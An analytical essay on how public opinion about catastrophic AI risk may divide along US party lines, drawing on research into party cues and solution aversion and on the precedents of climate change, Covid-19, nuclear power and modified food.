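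In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller explained how voters pick up party cues. People can't follow a cue they never hear, and they tend to reject one they know comes from the other side. So when leaders split, the people who follow politics most closely divide first. Early in the Vietnam War, most leaders supported it, and so did both liberals and conservatives who followed politics closely. Once prominent liberals opposed the war, attentive liberals turned against it, but attentive conservatives mostly did not.

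Suppose half of each party's supporters worry about AI, and one party's leader then dismisses the risk. If all his worried supporters hear him and 40% of them stop worrying, worry in his party falls from 50% to 30%. The other party stays at 50%, so a 20-point partisan gap appears although nobody has learned anything new about AI. If only half of his worried supporters hear him, the gap is 10 points. The other party may also react against him. If a fifth of its unworried supporters start to worry, worry there rises to 60%, and the gap is 30 points if everyone in his own party hears him.

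Opinion on extinction has moved more like that last reaction, because liberals' worry rose between 2023 and 2026 while conservatives' hardly changed. Views of AI in general moved differently. In May 2026, Axios reported that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the previous year, and the Democrats presumably didn't do so because they were following Trump.

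Trump has an unusually strong influence on his supporters' views. In a randomized experiment by Politico and the polling firm Public First, the median Trump supporter was willing to accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill Trump endorsed, according to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. Endorsements from other Republican lawmakers had less effect. If the same is true of AI, Trump changing his mind would sway more Republican voters than the dozen or so Republican lawmakers who have contradicted him.

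### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People may also reject a warning because they dislike what it would require. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea on climate change and crime. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a carbon tax or other regulation to deal with the warming, and others about free-market measures such as new green technology.

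Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reported that 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. Democrats' belief did not depend on the policy. The effect isn't limited to conservatives, since supporters of gun control in the crime experiment were more likely to play down the number of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

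The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If about 30 Republicans read each version of the climate text, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points. A much larger test suggests that messages in general have modest effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell and Kay, tried ten messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little by party. None of the ten increased donations.

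An unfamiliar remedy can sometimes make a warning easier to accept. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* reports an experiment in which people read about geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) as an addition to emissions limits. They then disagreed less along cultural lines about whether the science was valid. They were also slightly more concerned about climate change, although some researchers had expected a technical fix to reduce concern.

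People may be divided over whether to risk losing ground to China on AI, rather than over regulation itself. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which Americans split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, with Trump's voters especially keen to keep the lead. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% of voters preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI, while 14% preferred no regulation. The institute campaigns for such standards, but the majority is large enough to include many Republicans.

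Worrying about AI doesn't seem to mean that people want big government. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, people who saw AI as risky more strongly preferred plans that put safety first. Seeing a risk made less difference to whether they wanted governments or companies in charge.

### The nanotechnology experiment

Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested whether better information would reduce such division. They studied nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, because few people had taken sides on it. In one of their surveys, about 80% of people had heard little or nothing about it, yet about 90% had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues examined how people form such opinions.

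*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* describes an experiment with 1,862 adults that compared people who got no information with people who read a balanced account of the risks and benefits. Reading the balanced account made people's views diverge. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), those with pro-commerce values tended to conclude that the benefits were greater, while those with egalitarian or communitarian values tended to see greater risks. People with pro-commerce values were also more likely to know about nanotechnology already. This explains why earlier polls had found more favourable views among knowledgeable people, and it means that teaching everyone else might not win them over.

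Outside the laboratory, however, nanotechnology never became a party issue. No president campaigned on it, and few voters had to form an opinion about it. Conflicting values can make a technology easy to divide over, but someone has to give people a reason to divide, as politicians, companies and campaigners are already doing with AI.

### Four precedents

Climate change became a partisan issue slowly. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. Ten years later, a little under half of each party's supporters told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. In between, governments had negotiated a treaty to limit emissions, fossil-fuel companies had paid for campaigns that cast doubt on the science, and the Democrat Al Gore had become the best-known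 person warning about climate change.

The division over climate has risen and fallen rather than grown steadily, at least among politicians. *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, by Dana Fisher of American University, describes a study of Congress and of media coverage in four swing states from 2013 to 2017. Polarization shifted mostly with US political events and with changes in who was speaking. This suggests that leaders stir up the dispute when it is useful to them and can also let it fade.

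Covid-19 divided the parties within weeks. Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About* presents this as a case of solution aversion, in which people broadly agreed until masks and shutdowns arrived. But in mid-March 2020, before any state had ordered its residents to stay at home, Pew found that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans saw the virus as a major threat to public health. Trump had already called Democrats' criticism of his response "their new hoax". Party cues therefore probably came first, with the restrictions widening an existing gap.

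Leaders can't always reverse a division they helped to create. Trump's administration paid for the rapid development of Covid vaccines, but Republicans were less likely than Democrats to take them. Some of his supporters booed him at a rally in Alabama in August 2021 when he recommended vaccination. If he came to accept strict AI rules, he might have similar trouble persuading people who had believed his talk of a hoax.

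Party support for nuclear power has shifted over time. Both parties promoted it in the 1950s, but many Democrats turned against it in the 1970s as the environmental movement grew. Some later came back to supporting it out of concern about climate change. In 2024 Joe Biden signed a law to speed up the licensing of new reactors, which had passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 and the House by 393 to 13. Republicans still support nuclear power more than Democrats do, but about half of Democrats now favour building more plants.

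Pew found in 2016 that about four in ten Americans considered genetically modified food worse for health than other food, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. That year, with votes from both parties, Congress required labels on such food. The law let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package, and it overrode a stricter law in Vermont.

| Subject | Did party leaders take opposite sides? | Did the remedies fit an old party dispute? | Whom did the industry support? | Gap among voters |
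|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes, increasingly from the 1990s | Yes, over taxes and regulation | Mostly Republicans | Large after about ten years |
| Covid-19 | Yes, within weeks | Yes, over government power | No single industry was involved | Large within weeks |
| Nuclear power | At times | Partly, since it needs both subsidies and safety rules | Both parties | Moderate |
| Modified food | No | Weakly, over labels | Both parties | Small |
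| AI in December 2026 | Partly, because senior Republicans contradict Trump | Yes for licensing, less so for weapons tests | Both parties | From 1 point to over 20 |

Of the possible explanations, party leaders' positions best match the gaps among voters. Four cases can't prove that leaders caused those gaps, since politicians also take sides because their voters already have. The remedies for AI risk resemble those for climate change, and AI companies, like those behind genetically modified food, give money to both parties. Unlike Covid-19 measures, a rule on testing frontier models would not require ordinary people to do anything. How supporters frame a bill can also keep the parties from dividing over it, as happened in Idaho.

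### What a party fight could cost

Opponents of partisanship fear that each new president would undo the last one's policy. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and is out again under Trump. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months. But presidents took both actions largely without Congress. Obama's health insurance law passed in 2010 with no Republican votes and survived Trump's attempt to repeal it in 2017, partly because millions of people would have lost coverage. A law that requires tests of frontier models may be easier to repeal than the health law, because nobody can point to the catastrophe it prevented.

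A party fight could also make people distrust experts. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from about 85% in April 2020 to about two-thirds in late 2024, while Democrats' confidence fell only slightly. Party cues are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the conflict over Covid-19 also involved school closures and changing advice. Distrust of experts would matter for AI because few voters can judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous.

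Partisan division can also leave a bill without enough votes. In 2009 the House narrowly passed a bill to limit carbon emissions, with eight Republicans in favour, but the Senate never voted on it. Democrats held 60 Senate seats for part of that period, enough to overcome a filibuster, but some Democrats from coal and manufacturing states objected, and the party had few Republican votes to replace theirs. Democrats now have fewer seats and disagree about AI, so they need Republican votes even more.

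*AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an essay on LessWrong, compares AI advocates to an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about zoning. Her opinions on zoning may be right, but they make people wonder whether the asteroid is real. The essay blames the partisan divide over climate change partly on fossil-fuel interests and partly on activists who took up too many other causes. A reader replied that this is too simple, because close to half of the people planning to vote for Reform UK support climate action. The essay's advice to avoid other causes is easy to follow, but climate activists could not have stopped the oil industry's campaign or Trump's post by following it.

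### What a partisan champion could achieve

*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), also on LessWrong, argues the opposite, that AI safety needs a party willing to fight for it. It argues that politicians who champion a popular cause improve their own image rather than damage the cause's. On this view, Trump retreated on tariffs and on his immigration operation in Minneapolis because Democrats attacked him over policies that voters already disliked. People on the right also praised Bernie Sanders for opposing Flock's surveillance cameras, even while insulting him.

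The tariff example is weaker than it looks because financial markets may have influenced Trump more than Democrats did. He paused many of his tariffs in April 2025 after investors began selling US government bonds. A halt to frontier AI would probably hurt share prices, and garrison concedes that this would make Trump very hard to persuade. garrison also recommends supporting right-wing groups concerned about AI, rather than relying on Democrats alone.

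Partisan competition attracts attention. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts and 3,868 press releases from possible Democratic presidential candidates. The candidates' mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026. In their press releases, technology became the most common subject after jobs and the economy, but these releases were most often about data centers and banning phones in schools. A party can win votes from anger about technology without working on catastrophic AI risk.

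Clear differences between the parties would also help voters hold leaders responsible. Schneier and Nathan Sanders complained in March 2026 that few leaders were taking a strong stand on AI. If both parties only say they support "guardrails", voters can't reward the one that means it. The example of genetically modified food supports this argument in one respect, because the parties avoided a fight and passed a law together, but the law was weaker than many campaigners wanted.

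Climate policy shows that a determined party can pass major legislation alone, but only within limits. Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans cut back many of its tax credits three years later. Democrats used reconciliation, which covers only budget measures. They could use it again to tax AI companies or pay for government testing, but probably not to require companies to submit their models for testing.

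How much a repeal would matter depends on when the danger comes. Suppose one party passes a strict law that cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.4%, but the next president repeals it after four years. The law would have removed about 2.4 percentage points of risk in total. A weaker law with support from both parties that cuts the yearly chance only to 0.8% would need 12 years to remove as much. Someone who expects the worst danger within a few years has reason to prefer the strict law, if it can pass. It probably can't under Trump, and each year spent waiting for it gives up the smaller reduction that a compromise might have brought.

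### Choices for advocates

Advocates could try to keep catastrophic risk separate from other complaints about AI. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* recommends avoiding culture-war subjects and keeping any one group from becoming the symbolic owner of AI safety. It warns that ties to work on bias in AI models could make AI safety look left-wing, but advises against seeming hostile to that work.

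By contrast, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports one account of AI risk that appealed to both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in and finally to catastrophe. Focus groups are small and don't show how people would react after hearing the other side, but the result suggests that concern about everyday harms can lead people to worry about catastrophe too. A bill that tries to solve every complaint at once could still divide them, because it gives each group something to reject.

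Trusted messengers may help a little. In one campaign, researchers showed Republicans online videos about climate change from people chosen to appeal to them, and belief in human-caused warming rose by several points, according to Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*. Climate Advocacy Lab reports a smaller average effect across many studies, in which a message changed the mind of about one person in 43. Effects this small can't offset the influence of a president with a large following, but they might matter in a close Senate race.

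Persuading politicians directly looks more promising, since leaders' positions so closely match the divisions among voters. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, jointly called in May 2026 for mandatory safety audits of frontier models and tighter controls on chip exports. The audits appeal to people who fear losing control of AI, and the export controls appeal to people who fear China. A Republican could support both without accepting Sanders's views on business.

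Some readers of the LessWrong essay would rather join the left openly. One argued that the left's suspicion of profit would have kept safety-minded people from joining AI companies that then raced each other. Others replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and that safeguards need support from whichever party is in power. The first reply is partly out of date because Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and the second because Democrats are about to control Congress, though Trump keeps his veto.

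### Will old divisions absorb AI?

Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects AI to enter politics through existing divisions, as trade and immigration did. He sees a split over AI inside both parties, mostly among donors, staff and policy experts. Reid Hoffman and Bernie Sanders, for example, are far apart on it. Most voters care more about other issues and add their view of AI to the opinions they already hold.

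Saunders sees two ways the partisan split could reach voters. AI may threaten the value of a university degree, which matters to many Democrats' identity. It may also raise electricity bills, which has angered people in rural, Republican areas. Voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out half their city council over a data center. Saunders admits that older Democrats dislike AI more than the younger graduates whose jobs it threatens most, which is a problem for the theory about degrees.

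Research on earlier issues gives some support to the idea that AI risk could be absorbed into existing partisan disputes. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that the Americans who polarized did so across whole areas of policy rather than one issue at a time. This fits the finding that partisan gaps on AI widen when a survey question mentions regulation or Trump. Opposition to data centers fits less well, because it sets many Republicans against their own president. College degrees and electricity bills have little to do with extinction, but concern about catastrophic AI risk could still end up with whichever side wins the arguments over them.

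Saunders's idea can explain both division and agreement, which makes it hard to prove wrong, so he has tried to set some tests for it. The economist Arnold Kling predicts that the 2028 Democratic convention would boo anyone who spoke in favour of AI. The political scientist Andy Hall expects a real backlash if unemployment rises by about two points and people have a clear reason to blame AI. If that happens, or the revolt against data centers keeps spreading, and voters still haven't divided by party over AI within an election or two, Saunders says he will have mistaken a dispute among donors for a change in the country.
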